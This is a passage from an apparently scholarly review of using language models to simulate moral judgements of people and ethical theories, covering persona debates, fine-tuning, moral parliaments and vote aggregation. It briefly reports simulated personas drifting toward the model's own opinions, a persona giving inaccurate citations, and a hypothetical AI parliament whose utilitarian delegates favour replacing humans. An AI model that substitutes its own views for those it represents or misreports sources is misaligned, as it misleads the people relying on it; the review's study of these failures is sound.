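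Language models did about as well as the random forest on which party would best improve welfare, since party loyalty largely determines the answer. They averaged only 23% on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China, while the random forest reached 56%. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training made the models hedge on a sensitive subject. But two of the three models gave more varied answers than the real voters, which doesn't look like hedging.

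This method can't replace a survey of the target questions, because the prompt already contains the survey's overall results. It could help work out how individuals would have answered when only the overall results are available, but a new moral question would have no such results to put in the prompt.

Calibration on one version of a dilemma may also fail when the details change. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) compared 22 models with 132 people on 20 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. People became more willing to break the rule by 8 percentage points when the dilemma spelled out the good consequences, 10 when it vividly described the suffering this would relieve, and 12 when it replaced a stranger with a relative or friend. Most models, however, responded most strongly to the consequences.

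Agreement on the basic dilemmas did not reliably predict agreement on these shifts. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, matched the human majority on only 35% of the basic dilemmas. Yet when the prompt stressed consequences or suffering, its shifts were closer to people's than those of several models with better basic scores. The exact correlations are unreliable because there were only 20 dilemmas. Sauter and Schirmer could raise or lower a model's sensitivity by adjusting its internal activity while it answered, but choosing the right level would still require human judgements of the changed cases.

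### Training on human answers

Further training on human answers reduces more faults than any other remedy, as long as the model is tested on the same questions it was trained on. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on some participants' interviews, survey answers and responses to the target questions, then had it predict other participants' responses. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, or 95% of the human ceiling. It also came closer to the human data than Claude did in several respects, including the spread of answers and the links between questions.

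The personal data were essential. When trained with only demographic details, the same model reached 62.2%, barely three points above guessing the most common answer. Even with the full data, the trained model gave nearly everyone the same answer in the economic games. Similarly, Shi and Haupt's training on philosophers' answers reduced the average error but made the simulated philosophers less diverse.

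It is less clear that such training helps with new questions. In the mega-study, a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the panel's earlier answers did no better than the ordinary version. Centaur, a model other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments, also did no better, which may be because it was built on an older Llama model.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a more promising result from a model that predicts how groups of people answer surveys. The model can run on a laptop, and its training needed no interviews or individual records. On unseen questions from survey series covered in training, it misplaced about 4.5% of answers, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics and 5.6% for predictions that used the national figure. It was also right about the direction of differences between groups 84% of the time,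 compared with 77% for the statistical model.

These gains over simple methods are modest, and the advantage over general-purpose models disappeared on another set of new questions. On that set, the trained model misplaced 4.7% of answers, while Claude Opus 5.5, with a few examples in its prompt, misplaced 3.3%. Special training may therefore be more useful to someone who needs a small, private model than to someone who can use the best commercial one.

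### Training on an ethical theory

Training a model on an ethical theory requires examples of the theory applied to cases, rather than answers from a population. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues had another language model write these examples. They started with a version of the small open model Mistral 7B that followed instructions but had no safety training, and trained separate copies on examples based on four constitutions, each a list of ten principles. One constitution was consequentialist, one Kantian and one virtue-ethical. The fourth, called "subordinate", told the model to leave its ultimate goals to humans.

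The training examples started from requests such as how to ruin a colleague's reputation. Before this training, the model responded with suggestions like spreading rumours. Hermes 3, a much larger model, criticised the response using a constitution and rewrote it. Under the consequentialist constitution, for instance, its criticism cited the victim's distress and the harm to the workplace, and the rewrite advised against the plan. Each copy of Mistral was trained on 500 rewritten responses and 500 ordinary helpful ones.

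The researchers then tested the models on the 360 statements about ethics. The table gives the percentage of responses that supported each outlook by accepting a statement for it or rejecting one against it.

| Outlook tested | Before training | Consequentialist | Kantian | Virtue | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 61 | 82 | 16 | 59 | 25 |
| Deontology | 63 | 13 | 63 | 69 | 30 |
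| Virtue ethics | 93 | 72 | 80 | 90 | 42 |
| Deference to authority | 57 | 43 | 53 | 45 | 33 |

Consequentialist training had the clearest effect, increasing support for utilitarianism and nearly eliminating support for deontology. Kantian training greatly reduced support for utilitarianism but did not increase support for deontology. Virtue training changed little, because the original model's responses already agreed with almost everything a virtue ethicist would say. Most of the subordinate model's responses hedged, and only 5% explicitly rejected deference.

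In another version of the experiment, all the harmful requests concerned harassment, and the Kantian model's support for deontology rose from 63% to 96%. The model had evidently learned something about duty in general from examples of a single kind of wrongdoing. This result, which required no survey of Kantians, is the study's best evidence that a model can extend a theory to subjects outside its training.

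But the models learned Hermes 3's reading of each constitution, not the considered judgement of philosophers who hold the theory. The constitutions are also broad. The Kantian one includes Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection and the principle of double effect, while the consequentialist one allows rule-based versions and versions that require doing only enough good. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 rated how well the constitutions matched encyclopedia entries and passages from Aristotle, and another Claude model judged the trained models' responses. If these models share a mistaken idea of Kant, the checks would not reveal it.

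The study also tests general beliefs more than verdicts. Under every constitution, the right response to a request for help with harassment is to refuse, so the examples differed mainly in their reasons. A model that learns to say only consequences matter may still refuse to push the man off the footbridge, just as GPT-4o gave consequentialist reasons for refusing to spend an extra cent on flour. A better test would use cases where the theories require different acts and have philosophers from each school decide the right verdicts.

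## What changes when simulated theories and stakeholders argue with one another?

A simulated Kantian may give the right verdict when asked alone but abandon it as soon as somebody objects. Ethics committees reach decisions by discussion, so a simulation meant to help them has to stay faithful throughout a debate. Faithfulness in a debate is harder to check than a single verdict, because real people also change their minds when they argue, sometimes for good reasons.

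### Eight personas and 32 ventilators

Zohny built ADEPT to simulate debates in medical ethics, and its persona files, transcripts and votes are public. OpenAI's o3 plays every persona, following a separate file of instructions for each. The file names the theory or documents the persona is based on and sets its guiding principle, forbidden moves and style of debate. The Consequentialist, for instance, leans towards act utilitarianism, decides by expected value and may not treat rights as a final reason. The Front-Line ICU Nurse follows British critical-care guidance and looks for agreement within the team.

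The hospitals expect to have 32 ventilators for 58 patients within 72 hours, and the panel must recommend one of four rules:

1. Give the ventilators to the patients likeliest to survive in the short term, reassess everyone every 48 hours, and reallocate a ventilator if its user gets much worse.
2. Rank patients by the same survival score. If several tie for the last ventilator, hold a lottery with an extra ticket for people from the most deprived areas and for front-line health staff.
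3. Allocate the ventilators once, by survival score, and never take one away to give it to another patient.
4. Follow option 1, but add a point to the scores of essential workers.

Zohny ran the debate with two panels of six personas. Each persona made an opening statement, replied to the others and then voted in secret, giving reasons. Four personas sat on both panels. On the second, a deontologist and a legal arbiter, who decides by statute and precedent, replaced the Catholic bioethicist and the care ethicist.

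| Persona | Vote in first debate | Vote in second debate |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Option 2 | Option 2 |
| Intensive-care nurse | Option 1 | Option 2 |
| Consequentialist | Option 1 | Option 2 |
| Virtue ethicist | Option 2 | Option 3 |
| Catholic bioethicist | Option 2 | – |
| Care ethicist | Option 2 | – |
| Deontologist | – | Option 3 |
| Legal arbiter | – | Option 2 |

Both panels chose option 2 by four votes to two, but with different supporters. Judging by the votes, only three of the four continuing personas changed their final positions, although the paper's abstract says all four did. The disability-rights advocate chose option 2 both times.

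### Do the votes fit the views?

Zohny didn't ask real theorists, nurses or campaigners how they would vote, so we can only check whether each simulated vote fits the view it is meant to represent.

The consequentialist persona first cast the textbook vote, estimating that reallocating ventilators would save six to nine more patients than leaving them in place. In the second debate, it put the difference at less than 2% of survivors, or about one patient at most, and argued that lawsuits, staff trauma and lost public trust outweighed it. A utilitarian can count such effects, but the scenario hadn't changed, and the persona had no data for either estimate. Zohny also finds the new calculation suspiciously convenient.

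The deontologist's vote follows closely from its file. It rejected options 1 and 4 for using patients as means, and option 2 because extra lottery tickets deny people equal respect. Another Kantian might accept the tickets for deprived patients, arguing that everyone could will a rule that offsets an unfair disadvantage.

The Catholic bioethicist persona objected that reallocation makes one patient's death a means of helping another. A Catholic could reply that the death is not the means, because removing the ventilator frees it even if the first patient goes on breathing unaided. The persona was instructed to apply the principle of double effect, which distinguishes harm used as a means from harm that is a side effect. Its argument was recognisably Catholic, but other Catholic bioethicists might reach a different verdict.

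Its objection also fits option 3 better than option 2. Option 3 forbids taking a ventilator from one patient to give to another, whereas option 2 doesn't mention this. The care ethicist, the nurse and the legal arbiter all treated option 2 as a ban too. Their reading is reasonable, because options 1 and 4 explicitly allow reallocation, but it means the majority may have voted partly for a rule that wasn't in the text.

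The disability-rights advocate called option 2 the least damaging. It had complained that survival scores count long-standing impairments against disabled patients, yet option 2 applies those scores to everyone and holds a lottery only for the last machine. The advocate's own proposal, to recalibrate the scores and make a lottery the main method, was not on the ballot, so a committee would learn more about its view from the transcript than from the vote.

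Real nurses presumably disagree about reallocation, so whichever way the simulated nurse votes, some real nurse could vote the same way. A single persona can't show how many nurses would take each side.

### What two debates can show

Each panel debated only once, at a temperature of 0.7, so the same panel might vote differently if it debated again. Suppose a persona chooses one option with probability p and another with probability 1 − p, whoever else is on the panel. The chance that its votes differ between two debates is

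2p(1 − p).

A persona with no preference between the two options would change its vote by chance 50% of the time, and one that favours an option by 80 to 20 would do so 32% of the time. If all four continuing personas were like this and voted independently, at least three would change their votes 31% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second. The changes are therefore only weak evidence that the new members influenced the others. Zohny acknowledges that two debates are too few to show how the system usually behaves.

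There was also no vote before the discussion, so the ballots don't show whether the arguments changed anyone's position. The two majorities for option 2 don't count as independent support for it because, as Zohny notes, o3 itself may be biased towards policies that seem fair and uncontroversial.

Giving one model several roles doesn't guarantee several points of view. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had teams of simulated researchers write proposals and estimated how many distinct ideas each kind of team produced. Teams of experts from different fields scored 4.65, the lowest of five arrangements, while teams of junior researchers without a leader scored 8.08. Writing research proposals is a different task from judging right and wrong, but the result suggests that assigning a model six job titles may not produce six independent opinions.

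No human committee debated the ventilator case for comparison, but the trial shows that the personas can produce objections and amendments worth considering. The nurse persona, for example, suggested giving each patient five to seven days on a ventilator before any reallocation. The arguments still need checking, because the care ethicist persona supported its claims with inaccurate citations.

### When copies of one model confer

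Discussion can change a model's verdicts even when the model has no persona. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and five open models on sacrificial dilemmas. Alone, a model rated the harmful act once, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the case for six rounds, with instructions to seek consensus, and then each rated the act privately.

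The results are on a logarithmic scale, so an effect of β means that discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point by e^β. For personal dilemmas, such as pushing someone to their death to save five, β was 0.59, so the odds rose by a factor of 1.8. Ratings for impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch, did not change significantly. All six models became more accepting of the harm in at least one group size. The increase in odds ranged from a factor of 1.8 for GPT-4.1, where the effect was significant only in groups of three, to 5.2 for Gemma 3.

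One published transcript shows how this can happen. A parent must choose which of two children an enemy doctor will kill in experiments, and if the parent refuses, the doctor will kill both. Two copies of a model discuss whether choosing is acceptable. They begin with ratings of 2 and 3, and both finish at 6. One then gives a private rating of 7. The main reason for the change, that the parent acts under coercion, was already in the first message. After that, the copies mostly praise and repeat each other, and they use each higher rating to justify the next.

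Human groups also accept more harm for the greater good than individuals do. Keshmirian and colleagues cite a recent study that attributes this entirely to groups giving more weight to consequences. The models were less uniform. Groups of Llama 3.3 became more accepting even of some acts with worse overall outcomes, which conflicts with utilitarianism. On a questionnaire that separates two parts of utilitarianism, five of the six models became more willing to harm people for a good end. According to the paper's text, groups also became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, but its table shows no significant increase for any model and significant decreases for three. If the table is right, "more tolerant of harm" describes the change better than "more utilitarian".

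It is also unclear how much of the change is due to discussion. A model in a group wrote about each case seven times, while a model on its own wrote about it once. A fairer comparison would have one model reconsider the case six times without a partner.

### Who persuades whom?

In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) studied arguments between personas using 131 stories about relationship conflicts from a Reddit forum. They chose stories on which human judges had split evenly between blaming the narrator and blaming the other party. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged the stories as 500 personas that combined age, gender, country, class, politics and personality. Pairs of personas that disagreed then argued for up to five rounds, and after each turn they rated who was more to blame.

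The personas' politics and personality mattered most. Libertarian personas reached agreement more often than authoritarian ones, and when a debate ended in agreement, left-libertarians were especially likely to have kept their original answer. Open and agreeable personas also reached agreement often, but usually by changing their answer. Personas low in openness, agreeableness or extraversion were more likely to keep theirs.

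Some of this behavior is the models following instructions. The prompt described the disagreeable persona as selfish, arrogant and distrustful, so it unsurprisingly seldom gave in. The prompt also described the "open" persona as liberal and the "closed" one as tending to be conservative, so the effects of personality can't be separated from those of politics. Liu and colleagues compare the results with psychological research, but no real people with these characteristics debated the same stories.

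Another possible explanation for the left-libertarians' success is that their opponents drifted towards the model's default verdicts. GPT-4o blamed the narrator less without a persona than with any persona, and left-libertarians came closest to that default among the political groups. But Llama 4 Maverick blamed the narrator more without a persona than with its personas, and its debates followed broadly the same pattern, so drift towards the default can't be the whole explanation.

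The personas became more certain during the debate whether or not they changed their answers, so a confident final vote doesn't show that the debate settled anything. In the published figures, the typical probability of the chosen rating rose from roughly 75% before the debate to 99% at the end.

### Change of mind or persona drift?

A persona can legitimately change its verdict in response to a fact or argument that its own view treats as a reason. A consequentialist who learns that reallocating ventilators would provoke lawsuits should take that into account. But a Kantian should not give up a duty merely because breaking it would benefit more people. If a simulated Kantian does so and adopts the verdict the model gives by default, the likely cause is persona drift, in which the model's own opinions gradually replace those it is supposed to represent.

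Final votes alone can't distinguish the two, but a private vote before and after the debate helps, especially if real people do the same. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) had 2,788 Americans discuss controversial claims, such as "Euthanasia can be justified", in groups of four. Participants privately rated their agreement on a six-point scale before and after the discussion. Models then played these participants in the same discussions, given their demographic details, initial opinions and first posts.

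The standard deviation of the private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 points among people and by 0.34 among simulations run on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. One participant began and ended the discussion convinced that the mainstream news media did a bad job, but the simulated version said it had changed its mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale. Training on the human discussions reduced the average fall to 0.06, slightly less than among people, though the model still got some changes in individual opinions wrong.

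Newer models may have the opposite fault and change their answers too rarely. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), models including three versions of GPT-5.6 debated 50 political and social questions without personas. When told to be friendly, they said they strongly agreed with each other in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the group, compared with 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. Yet their final answers matched their initial ones in 92% to 97% of comparisons. Stated agreement is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has changed its answer. A persona that never changes its answer is also unfaithful if the person it represents is open to persuasion.

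Nobody has yet applied all the necessary checks to a panel of ethical theories, but they would be fairly simple:

- Repeat each debate many times with the same members before changing any of them, to see how much the votes vary by chance.
- Choose opponents who would pull the persona away from the model's default. If the default rating is 2, the persona's is 4 and the opponent's is 6, a move towards 6 suggests influence and a move towards 2 suggests drift.
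- Run the debate again with the opponents' reasons removed, leaving only their verdicts. A persona that moves just as far is conforming, not responding to arguments.
- Show the transcript to a human member of the group, such as a disability-rights campaigner, and ask whether the argument would have changed their vote.

The second check detects influence but doesn't show that the new verdict is better. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) makes the same distinction. It records each model's answer after every round and, when a question has no correct answer, counts a change only as influence. The human judge is the hardest to arrange, but only they can say whether a change is faithful to the group. One judge wouldn't be enough, because members of a group also disagree about which arguments are good.

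### Starting from what real people write

A model can also assist a debate without inventing anybody's opinion. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere presented one such system, the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher of public debate. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Three to five people each write down their opinion on a question such as whether Britain should adopt a universal basic income. A language model drafts a statement the group might accept, the participants criticise it in writing, and the model revises it. Participants preferred the revised statements to ones written by human mediators.

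The model can still misread somebody, but that person is there to object, unlike the nurses and campaigners whom ADEPT simulates.

Jarrett and colleagues then tested whether a model could take over part of a participant's role. They trained two models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, on opinions and criticisms from 1,828 people in Britain. These "digital representatives" wrote criticisms on behalf of 462 other people. Each representative received the question, the draft and the person's own written opinion, so it only had to predict how that person would react to the draft.

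The main test was whether the group ended up with an equally acceptable statement when models replaced participants, not whether the simulated criticism matched the real criticism word for word. Predicted approval of the final statement fell significantly with untrained models, but little or not at all with trained ones, even when they replaced everyone in the group. However, another model produced the approval scores, and no participants read the new statements.

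The final statement can also be equally acceptable when a digital representative represents its participant poorly. One participant supported a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model kept this warning. The smaller one wrote only that it agreed with the draft and that the draft captured the nuances well. Jarrett and colleagues observed that the mediating model tends to ignore unusual criticisms, so losing a lone objection may barely affect the final statement. They recommend digital representatives for testing decision procedures before people use them, not for replacing people in real decisions.

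## How much error can a count of simulated verdicts bear?

A single wrong verdict may reverse the result of a vote, whereas someone reading a simulated debate can ignore a bad argument. Whether errors change the result depends on the rule for combining verdicts, how evenly the verdicts are split, and whether the errors have a common cause.

### Two ways to combine ethical theories

People who are unsure which ethical theory is right can assign each one a credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. When the theories disagree about a case, a moral parliament gives each theory delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates negotiate and vote. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how an AI system could simulate such a parliament and do what it decides. In one example, utilitarianism has 40% of the delegates, and Kantianism and virtue ethics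 have 30% each. The utilitarians might want to replace humans with digital beings that use resources more efficiently, which the Kantians would firmly oppose. But these Kantians don't mind whether anyone's well-being improves, so the two sides can agree to keep humans and make them as well off as possible. Kant did think people have a duty to promote others' happiness, so even these hand-written Kantians don't quite match his theory.

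The second method, maximising expected choiceworthiness, also counts how strongly each theory favours an action. If c(t) is the credence in theory t, and s(t, a) is the score that t gives to action a, then

expected choiceworthiness of a = Σ c(t) × s(t, a),

summed over all the theories. The action with the highest total wins.

In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) had models supply the scores. They trained one copy of a small language model on each of the utilitarianism, deontology and virtue sections of ETHICS, and gave the three equal credence because philosophers support the theories about equally. On the ETHICS questions about everyday morality, the copies were right 76.5%, 71.5% and 77.1% of the time, respectively, and their combination was right 82.3%.

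Combining the scores evidently cancelled some errors, but only errors about common opinion, which ETHICS records. Three doctoral students in philosophy agreed with 14 of the 16 combined verdicts they could assess. All three thought the system would not help an expert in ethics, because it gave no reasons.

### One wrong vote

Suppose a parliament gives 40 votes to a utilitarian, 35 to a Kantian and 25 to a virtue ethicist. The utilitarian favours option A and the other two favour option B, so B wins by 60 to 40. If the model wrongly simulates the virtue ethicist as favouring A, then A wins by 65 to 35, a wider margin than in the correct result.

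A wrong verdict moves a voice's votes from one side to the other, so an error about a voice with weight w changes the margin by 2w. If that voice supports the true winner, the error reverses the result when w is more than half the true margin. Here the true margin is 20, so a mistake about either of B's supporters would reverse the result. A mistake about the utilitarian would only make B's victory unanimous.

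The exact weights make no difference in this parliament because any two theories can outvote the third. The result would be the same if each had a third of the votes. That is also true of Hendrycks's weights of 40%, 30% and 30%, unless the delegates bargain. Someone setting up such a vote would do better to check the verdicts than to debate whether Kantianism deserves 30% or 35%.

Both of Zohny's panels on ventilators chose the same option by four votes to two. If one of those four votes was wrong, the correct result could have been a three-three tie, and if two were wrong, it could have been a majority for another option.

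### Three voices that are usually right

Now suppose three voices have one vote each, and the model gives each one's verdict correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. If all three really favour B, the count is right as long as at least two of the simulated verdicts are right:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

So the count is right 89.6% of the time, more often than any single voice.

If the true verdicts are two for B and one for A, the count is right in two situations. Either the model gets both of B's supporters right (0.8² = 0.64), or it gets one of them wrong but also wrongly counts A's supporter for B (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.064). The count is therefore right 70.4% of the time, compared with 80% for a single simulated verdict, and about one in eleven of its correct results depends on two mistakes cancelling out.

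More voices don't solve the problem. The table compares three voices with eleven, still with 80% accuracy and independent errors.

| True verdicts | Three voices | Eleven voices |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 89.6% | 98.8% |
| Majority of one | 70.4% | 59.6% |

When a panel of eleven splits six to five, the count is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. A large panel is very reliable when all its members agree, but people seldom need a vote in those cases.

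The 80% figure is only an illustration, because hardly anyone has measured how often simulated verdicts are right when the theories disagree.

### When one model plays every voice

If one model simulates all the theories, its errors are probably not independent. Suppose that in one case out of five it gives its own default verdict for all three theories, and that it is otherwise correct. If the default is A and all three theories favour B, the count is right 80% of the time, compared with 89.6% if the errors were independent. Adding eight more theories that favour B would leave it at 80% if the model made the same error for them.

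Shared errors can make a count more accurate. If the true verdicts are two for B and one for A, this model gets the majority right 80% of the time, compared with 70.4% if its errors were independent. But all its errors favour the default, so over many decisions the parliament would drift towards the model's own opinions.

The errors would also be hard to notice. When all three voices favour B, the model wrongly reports that all three favour A only 0.8% of the time (0.2³) if its errors are independent, but 20% of the time with the shared error. Unanimity among voices simulated by one model is therefore weak evidence that the theories agree.

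*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a standard formula for what correlated votes are worth. If N voters' votes correlate at ρ, the share of them who vote for an option varies by chance as much as it would with

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent voters. Fifteen voices that correlate at 0.5 are worth fewer than two independent ones. However many voices one adds, the number never exceeds 1/ρ. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the variance of the vote, and *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that perfectly correlated models gain nothing from voting.

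Asking the same simulated Kantian a hundred times doesn't help much. It removes the chance variation between answers, but the majority answer will still be whatever verdict the model most often attributes to Kant, whether or not that verdict is correct.

Using different models helps only to a limited extent, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This happened more often when the models came from the same developer or were individually accurate, which suggests that better models are becoming more alike in their mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered legal questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions,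 compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

The researchers could see that the majority had failed because legal questions have an answer key. The same failure in a simulated moral parliament would look like consensus, since there is usually no key to check the verdict against.

### Wrong strengths

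Expected choiceworthiness can pick the wrong option even when every simulated verdict is right. Suppose two theories have equal credence. The first favours A with a strength of 10, the second favours B with a strength of 12, and each gives the other option 0. B then has an expected choiceworthiness of 6 and A has 5, so B wins. If a simulation halves the second strength to 6, A wins 5 to 3, although both simulated verdicts are still correct.

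A simulation whose answers vary too little could make this mistake. Simulated survey answers often vary only half to two-thirds as much as human ones, and a model that avoids the ends of the scale will make strong preferences look mild. Here a reduction of one-sixth is enough to produce a tie.

If the model weakened both preferences equally, B would still win. The result could change if it weakened one more than the other. In Ziaei's study, one model kept 83% of the human spread in five Western countries and 45% in seven others. If strengths of preference shrank in the same proportions, a Western group's preference would fall from 10 to 8.3 and a non-Western group's from 12 to 5.4.

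One remedy, used by Takeshita and colleagues, is to put all the theories on a common scale by dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation. This undoes any flattening that affects all of a theory's scores equally, but it also removes real differences in how much is at stake. With only two options, all theories that have a preference end up with equally strong ones, so the example becomes a tie that any difference in credence would break.

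Exaggerated strengths of preference are also a problem. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a rescue robot that can enter only one of two burning rooms. The right room contains one person who will die without help. The left room contains either four people or nobody, with equal probability. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory that slightly favors the left room and 1% in a deontological theory that strongly favors the right.

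| | Utilitarian score (99%) | Deontological score (1%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right because of a theory it almost entirely rejects, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. It follows the deontological theory whenever that theory's two scores differ by more than 99, and here they differ by 9,000. Kant never says whether breaking a duty should score −100 or −10,000, so a language model that supplied the number would be making it up, and that number could determine which way the robot goes.

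Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives. One drops the most extreme scores, up to a chosen share of credence, and averages the rest. The other ranks actions by their median score, weighted by credence, and they prove that it is never fanatical. Both methods send the robot left. With the median, though, a theory with more than half the credence always determines the ranking, however high the stakes are under the other theories, so their scores can't offset a mistake about that theory's verdict.

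### Losing a unanimous vote

Some circumstances make a theory less trustworthy. A robot with little computing power, for instance, can follow a rule more reliably than it can predict consequences. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, therefore let the credence in a theory vary with the circumstances and the action being evaluated. They prove that expected choiceworthiness can then violate the weak Pareto principle. This principle, which seems hard to reject, requires the combined ranking to place one action above another whenever every theory does.

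In their example, the robot can save either a stock of scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. An act utilitarian theory has a credence of 0.6. A two-level utilitarian theory, under which the robot follows rules where they exist and calculates consequences where they don't, has a credence of 0.4. Both theories favor saving the insulin.

| | Act utilitarian | Two-level utilitarian | Total |
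|---|---|---|---|
| Left room (insulin) | 1 (credence 0.6) | 4 (credence 0.4) | 2.2 |
| Right room (patient) | 0 (credence 0.13) | 3 (credence 0.87) | 2.61 |

Both theories require predicting consequences to judge the left room, so they are equally unreliable there and their credences stay the same. For the right room, the two-level theory can rely on a rule about saving lives, so its credence rises to 0.87. The robot saves the patient, contrary to the verdicts of both theories.

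Szabo and Modgil do not consider this a fault. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. In the best-known case, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted men at a higher rate overall, although women did better within departments. This happened because more women applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

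The comparison explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify the decision. The right room wins because the theory with the most credence there gives higher scores to everything. If act utilitarianism's scores for both rooms were three points higher, its preference would be just as strong, but the left room would win by 4 to 3. Adding the same number to all of a theory's scores can change the result when credences vary by action, though not when they are fixed. A model that inflated all of one simulated theory's scores relative to another's could therefore overturn a unanimous preference, even if it got every ranking and every difference in strength right.

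### Pooling the judgements of several models

In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined the judgements of different models instead of different theories. The models read summaries of 42,501 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum and rated how acceptable the behaviour was, from 0 to 1, under each of five headings from ETHICS. A statistical procedure then estimated a collective verdict for each heading, giving more weight to models whose ratings were more consistent with that verdict.

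The table shows how well four models, all now superseded, agreed with the collective verdict on three of the headings. The scores are F1 scores, where 100 is perfect agreement.

| Model | Justice | Deontology | Utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 88.7 | 78.6 | 78.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75.8 | 74.5 | 78.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.1 | 56.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 75.3 | 37.7 | 41.6 |

The models agreed fairly well about justice, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 often disagreed with the group on deontology. A parliament's deontological vote could therefore depend on which model simulated it.

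Yuan and colleagues adjusted how Llama 2 represents the word "deontology" internally, and its score rose to 59.0. After they added a fifth model to the group, the same adjustment raised the score only from 38.8 to 44.9. In a group of only four Llama models, agreement was so low that adjusting the weakest one made it worse. They consider this a strength, because their method doesn't create a consensus where none exists.

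They also tested the method by adding a fake model that rated every case 0 or 1 at random. A simple average followed the fake model more closely than any real one, because its ratings were the most extreme. Their weighted method largely ignored it. The weighting helps protect against noise, but not against mistakes the models share. If three models misrepresented Kant in the same way and a fourth represented him correctly, the procedure would probably treat the fourth as the unreliable one. The collective verdict is a consensus among models, and nobody compared it with the verdicts of deontologists.

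### Simulated voters and real ballots

Researchers can compare simulated votes with real people's ballots, as *LLM Voting* (2024) did using an experiment in participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. The models' votes were less diverse than people's. Personas brought the models closer to human preferences on some topics but made them more self-interested than real voters. No temperature setting made the votes both varied and realistic.

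The choice of voting rule can limit the effect of errors in simulated votes. *Generative AI voting* (2024) found that models matched human choices more consistently on simple majority ballots than on complex ballots with many options. Rules designed to spread benefits fairly among voters were also better at producing the right winners despite the models' errors. Simulated votes were most useful in place of people who were likely to abstain, because the alternative was no vote. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), however, argues from its results against replacing the public with simulated participants in policy decisions.

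### Predictions that people can check

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) combines a model's predictions with human checks to summarise a population's opinions in a few statements, each representing an equal share of the people. The model writes statements that a group might support and predicts how each person would rate them. The procedure finds the statement that would best satisfy one share of the population, adds it to the list, removes the people it represents, and repeats.

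If the model did both jobs perfectly, a list of five statements for 100 people would guarantee that no group of 20 or more could name another statement that they would all rate at or above some level while each rated their own assigned statement below that level.

To measure a real model's error, Fish and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write about their views on abortion and rate five statements. GPT-4o then predicted each person's rating of one statement from their written answers and their other four ratings. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two real ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. This figure was nearly as high (83.3%) when the two ratings were of the same statement by different people, so the predictions reflected differences between individuals as well as the popularity of the statements.

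The procedure then produced five statements, and a new sample of 100 Americans rated them. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to best fit their ratings, and 84 people said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". That was only six more than for five statements that GPT-4o wrote in a single attempt. The new ratings also allowed a partial test of the guarantee. The largest group with a shared complaint had five members for the procedure's list and nine for the single-attempt list, both well short of 20.

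Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, worked out how prediction errors weaken the guarantee. If no predicted rating is off by more than β points, and the model is otherwise perfect, a group of 20 may still have a complaint, but not one in which every member would gain more than 2β points. They also prove that no procedure relying on such predictions can guarantee anything better. The guarantee therefore weakens gradually as the largest error, not the average error, grows. On a seven-point scale, an error of three points would make it empty, since nobody can gain more than six.

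For important decisions, Fish and colleagues therefore recommend a final vote. Participants would rate the model's list of statements alongside statements written by other participants, and would adopt the list only if no human-written statement revealed a large enough group that the list had ignored. This check would use participants' real ratings, so it would not depend on how well the model had predicted their opinions.

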